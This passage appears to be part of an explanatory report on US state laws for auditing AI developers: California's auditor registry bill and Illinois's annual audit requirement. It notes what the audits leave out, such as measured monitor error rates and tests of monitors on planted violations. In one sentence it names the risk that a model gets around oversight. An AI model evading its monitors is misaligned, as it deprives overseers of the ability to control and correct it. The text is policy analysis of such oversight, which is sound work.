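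California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September, CIO Dive reports, one on how outside organisations can verify compliance with state law and one that creates a registry of AI auditors. The second bill, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), allows only registered auditors to audit the controls that state law requires from 2029. Auditors must explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their own methods. This would apply to an auditor that advertised its LLM judge as accurate at reading transcripts, but it doesn't require a developer to measure its monitor's errors. Auditors must also report material gaps in the evidence, which could include a refusal to let them see unflagged runs.

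The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of the largest models to have an independent audit every year from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls in detail. In July DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only AI law in the US with a third-party audit requirement.

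The law's audit rules don't require figures for a monitor's sensitivity or false-alarm rate. They focus on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so many ordinary violations by coding agents would fall outside them. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. If a developer promised in its framework to test its monitor on 299 new planted violations before every release, it would have to show the auditor that it had done so, but the law doesn't require it to make that promise.
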